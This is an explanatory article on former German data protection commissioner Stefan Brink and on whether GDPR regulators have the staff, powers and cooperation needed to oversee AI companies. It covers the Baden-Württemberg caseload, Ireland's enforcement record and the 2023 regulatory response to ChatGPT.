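# Stefan Brink on whether regulators have the capacity and resources to oversee AI

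## Brink's career and the authority he ran in Baden-Württemberg

Stefan Brink (born 1966) is a German lawyer and former judge. From 2017 to 2022 he ran the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-west Germany with just over eleven million inhabitants. Data protection authorities are independent public bodies that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Germany has a federal authority and others in the states. AI developers train their models on material full of personal data, so these authorities were dealing with AI companies before the EU had a law on AI. Brink has addressed whether they have enough staff, knowledge and legal power for this work, both from inside an authority and, since 2023, from outside.

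According to DSB Basel-Stadt's *Stefan Brink* (2023), a speaker biography from a Swiss canton's data protection office, after his doctorate Brink worked for the research service of Rhineland-Palatinate's parliament, then as a judge at the administrative court in Koblenz and as a research associate at the Federal Constitutional Court. From 2008 to 2016 he headed private-sector data protection at Rhineland-Palatinate's authority. In December 2016 the parliament of Baden-Württemberg elected him commissioner with 108 of 125 votes. The Greens had nominated him, although he belongs to the liberal FDP. Since leaving office he has directed wida, an independent institute in Berlin that studies the digitalisation of work, and he co-hosts a podcast on law.

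### What an authority can do, and who must pay for it

Under the GDPR an authority can demand information from a company and inspect its premises. It can issue warnings, order changes to the way a company handles data, or ban the handling altogether. It can also impose fines: up to 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover for some breaches, such as poor security, and up to twice that for graver ones. Advice is part of the job too. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *33. Datenschutz-Tätigkeitsbericht* (2018), his first activity report, Brink counted 21 separate tasks in a single article of the regulation, among them informing the public and advising parliament. (LfDI is the German abbreviation for the state commissioner for data protection and freedom of information, and for the office.)

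Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A firm that only makes the software others use has no such duties in that role, a gap Brink has criticised. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment leads the case, and Brink has complained about how some lead authorities do this. Market surveillance authorities, which belong to another branch of law, check whether products meet legal requirements. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, those products include AI systems.

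Article 52(4) of the GDPR obliges each member state to give its authorities the staff, technical means, money, premises and infrastructure they need to carry out their tasks and use their powers. It sets no ratio or minimum, so a government can argue about what "need" means. In his first report, Brink called adequate staff and money a mandatory precondition for independence. The state did not dispute this. In the bill adapting state law to the GDPR, which went through the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament, the drafters accepted that the new tasks would require more staff.

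### Staff and caseload

The state parliament paid for Brink's office to grow. In *Zum Leben zu wenig, zum Sterben zu viel* (roughly, "too little to live on, too much to die"), a comparison of the resources of Germany's data protection authorities, the political scientist Philip Schütz (2017) put the Stuttgart office at 34.5 posts in 2016 and 42.5 in 2017. In January 2018 Brink thanked the legislators for 20 new posts since the start of his term (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *LfDI Dr. Stefan Brink stellt den 33. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz vor*, 2018). The state budget then raised the number of civil-servant posts, which exclude salaried employees, from 46 in 2019 to 55 in 2020. One of the added posts was for the ePrivacy Regulation, a planned EU law that the European Commission abandoned in 2025.

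The authority gained posts for AI only in 2022, the last year of Brink's term and the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2022* (2022) lists two AI posts among that year's additions, along with two administrative posts for the office's training centre and three temporary posts for data protection in schools.

The clearest headcount dates from December 2025, three years after Brink left, when his successor, Tobias Keber, told a parliamentary committee that the office had about 75 people, equal to 64.3 full-time positions. It had shrunk slightly because temporary posts had lapsed. According to the minutes in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ständigen Ausschusses* (2025), the office oversaw 460,000 companies, nearly 87,000 clubs and associations, 4,500 schools and 1,101 towns and municipalities. That is about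 7,000 companies for every full-time position. Posts and full-time positions are not quite the same measure, but the office had clearly grown a great deal since 2016.

The same was true of the office's work. The table draws on the office's 2022 report and LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *41. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. Breach reports are the notices organisations must send when they lose or expose personal data.

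| Year | Complaints | Breach reports | Advice cases (excluding phone) | Inspections | Fine proceedings opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,048 | 68 | 1,515 | 16 | – |
| 2017 | 3,058 | 121 | 1,786 | 55 | – |
| 2018 | 3,902 | 900 | 4,440 | 13 | 138 (from May) |
| 2019 | 3,757 | 2,030 | 3,842 | 111 | 233 |
| 2020 | 4,782 | 2,321 | 3,285 | 31 | 174 |
| 2021 | 4,708 | 3,136 | 2,206 | 10 | 136 |
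| 2022 | 3,796 | 2,747 | 1,935 | 33 | 213 |
| 2023 | 3,817 | 2,913 | 1,682 | 71 | 185 |
| 2024 | 4,034 | 3,559 | 1,360 | 54 | 243 |
| 2025 | 7,673 | 4,059 | 934 | 33 | 314 |

Starting from 2016 slightly exaggerates the growth in complaints, because that year was a low point; the office had received 2,820 in 2014. Between Brink's first year and his last, complaints rose by about a quarter, with a temporary rise during the pandemic, while breach reports rose from 121 to 2,747. The new posts kept pace with complaints during his term, but breach reports added a new burden.

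### Fines as a threat, advice as the routine

Brink explained how he thought a small office gets results in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Drei Jahre DSGVO* (2021), an episode of the office's own podcast for the GDPR's third anniversary. German authorities, he said, had long had a "romantic" streak: explain to everyone how sensible data protection is, and they will do it. That had worked with the companies that cared anyway. The threat of fines then brought in what he called the second third, the firms that had been waiting to see whether anyone would really turn up. (He did not say what would move the last third.)

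Brink said his office did not fine very often, "but the threat works fantastically". He wanted to use sanctions only when nothing else would work, and otherwise wanted the authority to help and explain. He also admitted that his team was "relatively small" and that it could not have achieved nearly so much without the data protection officers inside companies and public bodies, who advise their own employers on the law. They gave the same advice as his office in thousands of places his staff would never visit.

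In 2020, Brink fined the health insurer AOK Baden-Württemberg more than 1.2 million euros for not regularly monitoring and adjusting its data protection. On 30 September of that year, he prohibited the city of Tübingen from keeping a list of "conspicuous" and criminal refugees and ordered it to delete the data. The Tübingen case depended on a largely new power. Brink had noted in his first report that the GDPR gave him more scope than before to enforce the law against public bodies by order.

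Cases of this size were rare. In 2018, the first GDPR year, the office's fines totalled a little over 100,000 euros, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *LfDI Dr. Stefan Brink stellt den 34. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz vor* (2019). In 2022, the office opened 213 proceedings and issued 19 fines.

### How far the method stretches a small staff

There is decent evidence that companies began acting on the GDPR before anyone punished them. Requests for advice rose by about 150 percent in 2018, when the office had barely begun to issue fines, and more than 20,000 people attended its training events. A survey by the German chambers of commerce found that about 75 percent of companies had implemented the GDPR at least in part. Brink wrote in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *35. Datenschutz-Tätigkeitsbericht*, which covers 2019, that this matched his experience. But the companies assessed themselves,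 and "in part" can describe very different levels of compliance. The new law was also widely discussed across Europe in 2018, so the survey figure cannot isolate the effect of fines.

An earlier check allows a clearer before-and-after comparison, though of publicity rather than fines. From March 2016 the office repeatedly tested company websites in the state for encrypted connections. In June 2016 only 5.5 percent offered one that was reasonably secure. Early in 2017 the office published the poor results and raised them in talks, and by June 2017 the share was 14.8 percent. LfDI Baden-Württemberg mentioned other possible explanations for the increase. Some old sites had gone offline, and a new service, Let's Encrypt, was issuing the necessary certificates for free. Let's Encrypt's share of the certificates on encrypted sites rose from 6.7 to 25.7 percent over the same twelve months. Publicity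 may well have helped, but the free certificates probably account for a good part of the increase. In September 2017 just three of the sites met the standard that Germany's federal IT security office recommends.

Other findings in the 2019 report fit poorly with Brink's account. He wrote there that, contrary to expectation, sanctions were not the main concern of companies and other controllers in the state, and he suspected this was because he had reassured them. Two years later he credited the threat of fines with the breakthrough. Both statements could be true if fear got companies started and mild enforcement then calmed them down, but a threat is less effective once people stop worrying about it. Even at the 2019 rate of 111 inspections, a record, it would take about four thousand years to inspect each of the state's 460,000 companies once, and some of the 2019 visits were to police stations.

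Organisations' fear of sanctions also made work for Brink's staff in Stuttgart, who had to read the reports it prompted. Germany's data protection authorities reviewed their experience with the GDPR in 2019, in a working group that Brink's office chaired, and found that this fear led organisations to report many incidents that were not breaches, or whose risks they had long since removed.

Threats also don't help much when an organisation lacks the means to comply. In the summer of 2019 the office sent 50 questions to all 1,101 municipalities in the state, and 968 took part. Almost a third had not begun the basic inventory of what personal data they process and why. The office concluded that the municipalities were willing but lacked know-how, staff and support. Advice can supply some of the know-how, if the authority has people free to give it.

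Brink's own testimony is most useful on that proviso. In the foreword to the LfDI Baden-Württemberg report for 2019, he called his office one of the best equipped in Germany and Europe and said it had no trouble filling vacancies, even technical ones. However, he said advice and inspection each worked well "but not at the same time", because there were too few staff. The office had focused on advice in 2018, then reluctantly cut back on it in 2019 to carry out inspections. He said citizens still waited too long for an answer, and the same year he told the business magazine Wirtschaft im Südwesten that his staff were running four to eight weeks behind on complaints. The table supports his account for 2018 and 2019. After that both columns fall, and in 2021 the office carried out ten inspections, in a period when complaints were at their highest of his term and pandemic measures took up much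 of its attention.

This matters because Brink's method depends on inspections, which make the threat of punishment credible, and on advice, which the office offers instead of punishment. The method gives a small staff more influence than its size suggests, but the office still needs some people who aren't busy answering letters.

The reserve has since come under much heavier pressure. Complaints nearly doubled in 2025. On 4 December Keber expected well over 5,000 for the year, perhaps 6,000, but the total was 7,673. Based on the staff figures, that is about 119 complaints per full-time position, compared with about 72 per post in 2017. Keber told the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg committee that people increasingly use AI to write their complaints, while his staff must still answer them in person. In his foreword to the LfDI Baden-Württemberg report for 2025, he took the rise as a sign that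 people care about their data, and said that complaints and more complex tasks were taking up all of the office's capacity.

Brink's tools, threats and advice, can do little about this kind of growth in complaints. They can reduce violations by companies, which in time gives people fewer reasons to complain. But they don't affect the effort of writing a complaint, which a chatbot has cut to a few minutes. When complaints fell by almost a fifth in 2022, the office partly credited its advice and training, though it put the end of pandemic restrictions first. Three years later, after much more training, the number had doubled.

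The work that suffered included some that Brink had relied on. Individual advice cases fell to 934, about a fifth of the 2018 figure, and inspections fell to 33, less than half the 2023 figure. The decline in individual advice is partly deliberate, because the office moved towards courses that reach more people at once, but course registrations also fell, from 4,470 in 2024 to 3,205. Written guidance has held up better. In 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in another state, drew on the office's discussion paper about the legal bases for AI when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' data.

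The office also continued to issue fines. heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches* gives the office's 2025 total as 101 fines worth 308,850 euros, more than five times as many fines as in 2022. Most were small. One fine of 120,000 euros, for a car dealer whose customers' identity documents had fallen off a waste lorry, made up more than a third of the sum. All 101 fines together amounted to about a quarter of the fine Brink had once imposed on the AOK.

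Other states are in the same position. In neighbouring Hesse, complaints rose by 58 percent to 6,070 in 2025, while staff numbers have not changed for years. Hesse's commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, has announced that his office will have to set priorities and that people will wait longer for a decision.

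## What Brink learned from enforcing the GDPR against large technology firms

Brink's office could inspect a car dealer or a town hall in Baden-Württemberg whenever it had the staff, but not Google or Facebook, which have their EU headquarters in Ireland. In the LfDI Baden-Württemberg podcast of 25 May 2021, Brink praised the threat of fines but said that some authorities lacked the resources to enforce the law and some lacked the will. He added that even a strong authority often couldn't reach the company that had made the software. He called much of what he had seen in three years under the GDPR "really frustrating".

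### Authorities that can barely run themselves

Brink said that some authorities elsewhere had still achieved a lot if they managed their own administration. He didn't name them, but he did not mean his own office, which was well equipped.

Austria has since become a well-documented example of an under-resourced regulator. The country's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, reported in its *Datenschutzbericht 2024* (2025) that each of its lawyers had more than 100 open cases on average, which made it practically impossible to finish them on time. Of its 72 staff, 19 were interns. Its budget rose from 5.7 million euros in 2024 to 6.1 million in 2025 but was due to fall to 5.9 million in 2026. With costs also rising, the authority could no longer replace most of the interns. It ended 2025 with 58 people, according to *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, an overview by the Austrian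 law firm E+H.

In its July 2025 newsletter, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) listed the services and activities it was cutting back. It shortened its telephone hours and began answering written legal questions by referring people to its website. It would open investigations on its own initiative only when it had a concrete suspicion of a serious breach. It would also attend working groups of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, only when a topic was of real interest to it. That last cut also affects other countries, because the authorities use those groups to work out a common interpretation of the law.

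Two campaign groups, noyb and epicenter.works, announced a complaint to the European Commission, which can open infringement proceedings against Austria. noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* argues that the government is breaching its duty under Article 52(4) of the GDPR to fund the data protection authority properly, and that Germany spends about twice as much per head. noyb exaggerated when it said the authority would no longer investigate companies on its own initiative, because the authority had reserved such investigations for serious cases and planned a themed round of inspections every year. But the shortage is hardly in dispute. In July 2026 a speaker for the Social Democrats, who belong to the governing coalition, told the Austrian Parliament (2026) that the party would have liked more money for data protection but the budget didn't allow it.

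### How one country's authority becomes everyone's problem

A weak authority in Dublin affects the whole EU, while a shortage in Vienna mainly hurts people in Austria, because of the GDPR's lead authority rule, also known as the one-stop shop. If someone in Stuttgart complains about WhatsApp, the Stuttgart office passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), since WhatsApp has its EU headquarters there. The DPC investigates and writes a draft decision, to which the other authorities concerned can object. If they and the DPC can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision.

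The other authorities can therefore toughen a draft that they find too mild. If no draft arrives, they have to wait, and can take only urgent, provisional measures on their own territory.

Companies also have some say in who supervises them. FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, has pointed out that the big digital firms can choose fairly freely where to put their headquarters, and that many chose Ireland. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) called Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the bottleneck of enforcement against these firms. ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC's Failure* put the number of people affected at 448 million.

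Brink said it was no secret that some authorities had no great interest in strict enforcement. He said the Irish, Luxembourg, Polish and Hungarian authorities drew massive criticism from their counterparts, but he gave no examples. The charge looks weakest for Luxembourg, which in the same year fined an American online retailer 746 million euros. ComplianceHub ranks that fine as the second-largest under the GDPR.

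On Ireland, he was describing a real dispute. Two months earlier, Germany's federal commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, had written to a committee of the European Parliament that he had forwarded 50 complaints about WhatsApp to Ireland's DPC and that it had not decided any of them, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data regulator sparks row with EU colleagues on Facebook oversight*. The DPC said the committee had relied on inaccurate and incomplete information. In December 2021, several members of the Parliament asked the European Commission to open infringement proceedings over the DPC's work. The justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, rejected some of their criticism, according to Hunton's *European Commission Defends Irish Data Protection Commissioner*.

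### Ireland's answer, and its fines

A month before the podcast, the head of the DPC had replied to the main accusation, that Ireland was deliberately refusing to regulate multinationals. Helen Dixon (2021), in *5-Minute Opening Statement*, rejected it before a committee of the Irish parliament. Her office had worked on 87 full inquiries in 2020. She said there was little case law, so her staff had to reason through each inquiry from first principles. She also could not set the pace alone, because the authorities decide cross-border cases together.

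Later events have partly supported her. On the day Brink spoke, the DPC's GDPR fines totalled 875,000 euros, and Twitter, fined 450,000, was the only large platform among the recipients. Three months later the DPC fined WhatsApp 225 million. It fined Meta 1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok 530 million in 2025, and by April 2026 the total had reached 4.04 billion, according to the Data Protection Commission's running list, *Fines*. Ireland imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. The WhatsApp inquiry has a 2018 file number, so the DPC was already working on it when Brink complained of a lack of interest.

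Other authorities deserve part of the credit for Ireland's big fines, though. ICCL's *2023 DPA report* (2023) found that they had overruled 75 percent of Ireland's cross-border decisions, excluding amicable settlements. The number of decisions must have been small, since leaving out three of them would have raised the share to 88 percent. Even so, the evidence fits a slow authority, often at odds with its colleagues, better than one that refused to act. Delay isn't unique to Ireland. In August 2025, Austria's authority ordered YouTube to answer a user's request for data, on a complaint that noyb had filed in 2019, as The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Austria orders YouTube to comply with EU data access requests* reported.

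The DPC has collected only about 20 million euros of its fines, half a percent of the total, and 17 million of that came from one 2022 fine against Meta. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only once a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Des Hogan, one of the commissioners who succeeded Dixon, told Irish parliamentarians in February 2026 that the large platforms had challenged every fine but two. He said the DPC was not on a "neutral field" against their lawyers and asked whether the state wanted to field similar teams, according to the Irish Examiner's *Commission facing Big Tech's 'very well-resourced legal teams' in data protection cases*. Brink's method in Stuttgart depended on companies believing that they would have to pay, and a company that can expect years of appeals has less reason to believe that.

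### The sack and the donkey

Brink's complaint about software makers would have applied even if every authority in Europe had been well funded and willing to enforce the law. The GDPR binds controllers and processors (service providers that handle data on a controller's behalf), but not manufacturers as such. Brink called this a design flaw that legislators urgently needed to correct. He said the GDPR's requirement of data protection "by design" and "by default" works only if the designers are involved.

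In Brink's example, an authority finds a problem in a program and approaches a business that uses it, because the business is the controller. The business apologises, saying that it bought the program off the shelf and doesn't believe it could get a giant, perhaps monopolistic, supplier to negotiate seriously. The authority can then put pressure on the business or give up. Brink used a German idiom to describe pressing the business: beating the sack when you mean the donkey. The supplier could fix the fault for every customer at once, but it is not a party to the case.

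In an invented example of how this would work with AI, an engineering firm near Stuttgart licenses a tool that ranks job applicants and runs it on its own computers. A rejected applicant complains, and the authority asks the firm what personal data the ranking depends on. The firm doesn't know, so it asks the supplier, which sends a brochure that doesn't answer the question. The authority can order the firm to stop using the tool, which helps that firm's applicants. But the supplier keeps selling the tool to others, and the authority would need a new case for each customer.

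The current law has some merit, since the firm chose the tool. If authorities hold enough customers responsible, customers will start asking suppliers for something better. This can work where customers have a choice of suppliers, but it fails with the near-monopolist in Brink's example. It also takes a small office a lot of work to change one product this way.

Sometimes the sack has earned its beating, too. The Datenschutzbehörde dealt in April 2025 with a spa hotel that kept its employees' private phone numbers on a digital staff platform, where colleagues could see them. The hotel pointed to the privacy information from the company that ran the platform. The authority found against the hotel, because it should have told its staff itself what legitimate interest it was pursuing. No supplier could have done that on the hotel's behalf. (The supplier was also a processor, so the GDPR did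 bind it to some extent.)

The gap is narrower for AI developers than Brink's example suggests, because a developer is often a controller itself. A company that gathers people's posts to train its own model, for instance, decides both why and how to process them, so an authority can deal with it directly, as several did with OpenAI in 2023. The Data Protection Commission opened such an inquiry in 2025 into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A developer is also a controller when it runs a chatbot for the public and keeps the conversations for its own purposes. If it only runs the tool on a customer's instructions, it is a processor. If it hands over a finished model that the customer operates alone, it is only the manufacturer for that use, and the problem Brink described remains.

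One company can hold all of these roles at once. Dixon said in May 2026 that firms had contested their legal status "in almost every big case", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026). Brink did not treat the gap in the law as a full excuse. People were demanding that the authorities do more about manufacturers and online tracking, and he said the authorities owed them that.

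### The five-year warning

At the end of the podcast, Brink said the authorities had to develop a common understanding of their work within five years, or the whole GDPR project would be fundamentally in question. He didn't say whether he was counting from 2018 or 2021, so his deadline was either May 2023 or May 2026.

Both dates have passed, and the GDPR is still in force. The common understanding has only partly developed. At the event in May 2026, Dixon credited the GDPR with thousands of resolved complaints and a professional corps of data protection officers, but called the one-stop shop "at best a partial success". She said the early cross-border cases had led to disputes at every step, and many were still unresolved. She attributed this largely to the GDPR's lack of detailed procedures, which left each country to apply its own administrative law.

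The EU has now written those procedures. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), a lead authority has 12 months to submit a draft decision in simple cases and 15 months in others, with one extension of up to 12 months if the case is complex. It must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months, so that they can object to the scope of an investigation before it is finished. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of a need to act can take provisional measures in its own country.

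The DPC opened two inquiries into Meta in late 2018 and decided them in December 2024. Under the new limits, a draft decision would have been due around the beginning of 2021.

But a late decision is still valid, and the regulation sets no penalty for an authority that misses its deadline. A court will consider the delay only if a complainant sues over inaction. The digital rights network EDRi warned in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025) that the text may entrench old problems. According to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the regulation applies from 2 April 2027. That is almost a year after the later of Brink's two possible deadlines.

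### What money would fix

Of the faults Brink lists, only the lack of staff can be fixed directly with money. The DPC told the Irish government in 2025 that it had 280 people and 29.4 million euros a year, while the European Commission had 270 people and 55 million euros for a single law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The DPC asked for about 10 million euros more for 2026 and got 3 million, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025).

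But extra staff don't automatically work on the big cases. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before. Dixon has pointed out that the GDPR sets no priorities, so authorities work through complaints in the order they arrive, including quarrels between golf club members over scores and camera footage. When Austria's authority ran short of money, it put complaints first because people have a legal right to have them handled. The money also has to go to the country whose authority handles the case. Brink's office had to send its WhatsApp complaints to Dublin, however well equipped it was.

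Unwillingness is harder to judge, because from outside it can look like overload. The Irish Times' *GDPR complaints system is an unfair burden on Ireland* (2023) blamed an unmanageable load placed on a small country's underfunded regulator. To the extent that this is right, a bigger budget helps, but it won't make an unwilling authority act, and someone else then needs the power to take over the case. Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, propose central enforcement for cases of common European concern. Herke Kranenborg, a lawyer at the European Commission who was speaking for himself, backed a similar idea at the event with Dixon. Either version would require amending the GDPR.

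More money for regulators cannot close the gap in the GDPR's coverage of manufacturers. Neither can the new procedural regulation, which defines the party under investigation as a controller or processor. Only a law that regulates companies as manufacturers can close it, as the AI Act does for providers of AI systems.

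## ChatGPT in 2023: authorities that did not know the product

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, from processing the data of people in Italy, and the service went offline there.

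The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its later decision on the case, lists the reasons for the order, which went well beyond the bug. The authority suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT got facts about people wrong and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

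That April, Brink published the *Open letter to the US company Open AI* with Rolf Schwartmann, a media law professor who chairs the German data protection association GDD, and Axel Voss, a Member of the European Parliament who was working on the AI Act for the conservative EPP group. They called the Garante's block premature because the authorities still lacked "a clear picture" of what OpenAI's products were and how they functioned. They wrote that the state should not act "out of the blue" when it supervises companies. The German version, *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, has "ins Blaue hinein", which is closer to "blindly", so they were objecting more to a decision made without facts than to a lack of warning.

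The three wanted Europe to fit ChatGPT into existing law rather than leave it alone, and for that they needed OpenAI to explain what it had built.

| What the signatories asked about | What an authority could check with the answer |
|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Whether OpenAI had a legal basis for collecting it, and whether it included specially protected data, such as health data |
| Parameters that were decisive in programming the bot | Whether its answers are likely to discriminate, or are open to manipulation |
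| Purposes of the processing, and who stores the data | Whether OpenAI uses what people type for more than it has told them |
| How OpenAI will finance the service | Whether users' data will become a source of income, for instance through advertising |
| Security, and whether OpenAI anonymises what users enter | Whether a leak would connect people's questions to their names |
| Responsibility and liability for false or illegal results | Who must correct a false statement about a person, and who pays for the harm |

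They also had the customers in mind. A company that uses ChatGPT at work is responsible for that use under the GDPR, as with any other software it buys, and it can hardly meet that responsibility without knowing how the product works.

Unlike an authority, the three could not make OpenAI reply. They could only give the GDD's email address and write that they were waiting impatiently. OpenAI does not appear to have answered them publicly.

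### What the Italian block achieved

The sequence of events in Rome supports Brink on one point, that the Garante acted before it asked questions. It blocked ChatGPT on 30 March and sent OpenAI its first questions, including how the product worked, on 4 April.

But anyone who opened the website could see several of the faults, so the Garante didn't need to understand neural networks to object to them. The privacy policy was only in English, and the website gave new users no link to it before they entered their data. The policy contained nothing for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the internet for training.

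The GDPR also requires a controller to be able to prove that it complies. OpenAI told the Garante that it had started documenting its legal basis on 11 January 2023, six weeks after it released ChatGPT, and had finished a first draft on 24 February. It argued that the GDPR had not applied to it before people in the EU began using ChatGPT as a service. If a company has not documented its compliance, it is partly to blame for what the authority doesn't know, and an authority that waits to learn more before acting rewards the company for that failure.

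Another passage in the letter is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. Brink and colleagues wrote that Europe does not use technologies merely because they exist, but because of a democratic decision in their favour. Nobody had made such a decision about ChatGPT, so one might expect the service to pause while the authorities ask their questions.

The better argument for Brink's side is proportionality. The block cut off everyone in Italy, whatever they used ChatGPT for, over faults that OpenAI could partly fix within weeks. Sitting commissioners also had doubts. Dieter Kugelmann, who led the German authorities' AI task force, called the block legally "risky and on shaky ground", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT*. He added, however, that ChatGPT would face a ban in Germany if OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data. Thuringia's commissioner, Lutz Hasse, said that the rule of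 law required authorities to gather the information first, according to the press release TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023).

The block did, however, change the product quickly. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the block on nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI said on 28 April that it had met those seven, and the service was back in Italy, as Chan reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (2023).

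By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models on personal data and put links to its privacy policy where people would see them before signing up. It had given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data or asking for its deletion, and users could keep their conversations out of training. Its stated legal basis for training was "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. New users had to enter a date of birth. Those under 13 could not open an account, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed. Some of these changes also reached users in other EU countries, where the authorities had not blocked ChatGPT.

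OpenAI had not fully solved one of the seven problems. The Garante wanted people to be able to have false statements about themselves corrected, or have their data deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it was still researching corrections and offered the same form and an email address.

The two conditions that fell due after ChatGPT's return went less smoothly. The Garante had ordered an information campaign on radio, on television, in newspapers and online, and was to approve the contents beforehand. OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers, and its chief technology officer gave an interview to one of them, without consulting the authority, which objected strongly. For age verification, OpenAI chose an outside firm, Yoti, only at the end of September, just within the deadline. Checking ages is harder than moving a link, but OpenAI was probably also under more pressure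 while its service was offline.

The block was less effective at getting information. OpenAI answered the questions of 4 April on 19 May, three weeks after the service had returned, and answered a second set more fully in November. It said that more than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also said that it could not exclude personal data from the start, because the model needed it to learn how language works. These answers cover much of the first item in the open letter, and the Garante got them by asking. The earlier block may have made OpenAI more forthcoming, but the Garante also had the power to compel an answer. The Garante blacked out some of OpenAI's answers in the published decision, so companies that use ChatGPT still know less about it than the Garante does.

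Ireland's DPC later combined the two approaches. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the DPC asked the other authorities for a common position during the pause, and Meta went ahead almost a year later with clearer notices, better ways to object and new technical safeguards. Nobody lost a service they were already using. But this works only when an authority hears of a plan in time. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and says it did not expect the product to become a major consumer service.

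### The questionnaires

The German authorities did roughly what Brink recommended. According to DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, they drafted a joint list of questions in April 2023 that most of the state commissioners planned to send to OpenAI, and Schleswig-Holstein's authority published it on 19 April. The authorities wanted answers by 11 June. Marit Hansen, Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner, wanted to know whether OpenAI had assessed the risks to people's data and had them under control, according to The Local's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT* (2023).

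OpenAI's answers led to more questions. In October 2023, Kugelmann's own authority in Rhineland-Palatinate, where Brink had worked until 2016, sent another 79, according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023). These covered the technology in more detail. *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Loschelder, says the authorities wanted to find out whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data, how it handles health data and other sensitive data, and whether people can get their data corrected or deleted.

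The German authorities have published no outcome. In Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker *Germany*, the last entry for the Rhineland-Palatinate case is dated 26 October 2023 and lists the case as "under deliberation". Hesse sent OpenAI a second order for information that same month, and no decision there is publicly known either.

At European level, the EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the national investigations, and the taskforce drew up a joint list of questions for OpenAI. After 13 months it published a report with "preliminary views", while the investigations continued. The taskforce accepted that OpenAI's openness about ChatGPT's limits helped people avoid misreading its answers, but found the company's measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*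 (2024) reported.

Some of the most basic legal questions were still open in autumn 2024. On 5 November, Brink attended an EDPB hearing on AI training data, which followed from the DPC's request about Meta. He discussed it on the podcast he hosts with the lawyer Niko Härting. The episode notes, collected in My Podcast Data's *PinG-Podcast "Follow the Rechtsstaat"*, list the questions at issue: whether AI models contain personal data, whether legitimate interest is a sufficient legal basis, who checks how a company has weighed the interests, and whether unlawful training "infects" the later use of a model. The notes do not include Brink's own answers.

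The EDPB answered in December 2024 with its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities have to examine each one. Legitimate interest can be a sufficient legal basis if the company passes a three-step test. Unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the developer has anonymised the model. The opinion gave the authorities a common method two years after ChatGPT's release. To apply it, they still need much of the information that Brink and his co-signatories asked for.

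### The Italian fine and the court in Rome

On 2 November 2024, before the opinion was issued, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had informed people poorly, had no system to check ages, and had not carried out the campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023. OpenAI said it had reported the breach to the Irish DPC within 72 hours and had assumed the DPC would pass the report on.

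On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court held that the Garante had lost authority over the case to Ireland on 15 February 2024, when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The GDPR does not explicitly say what happens if a company sets up its first EU base in the middle of an investigation. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision.

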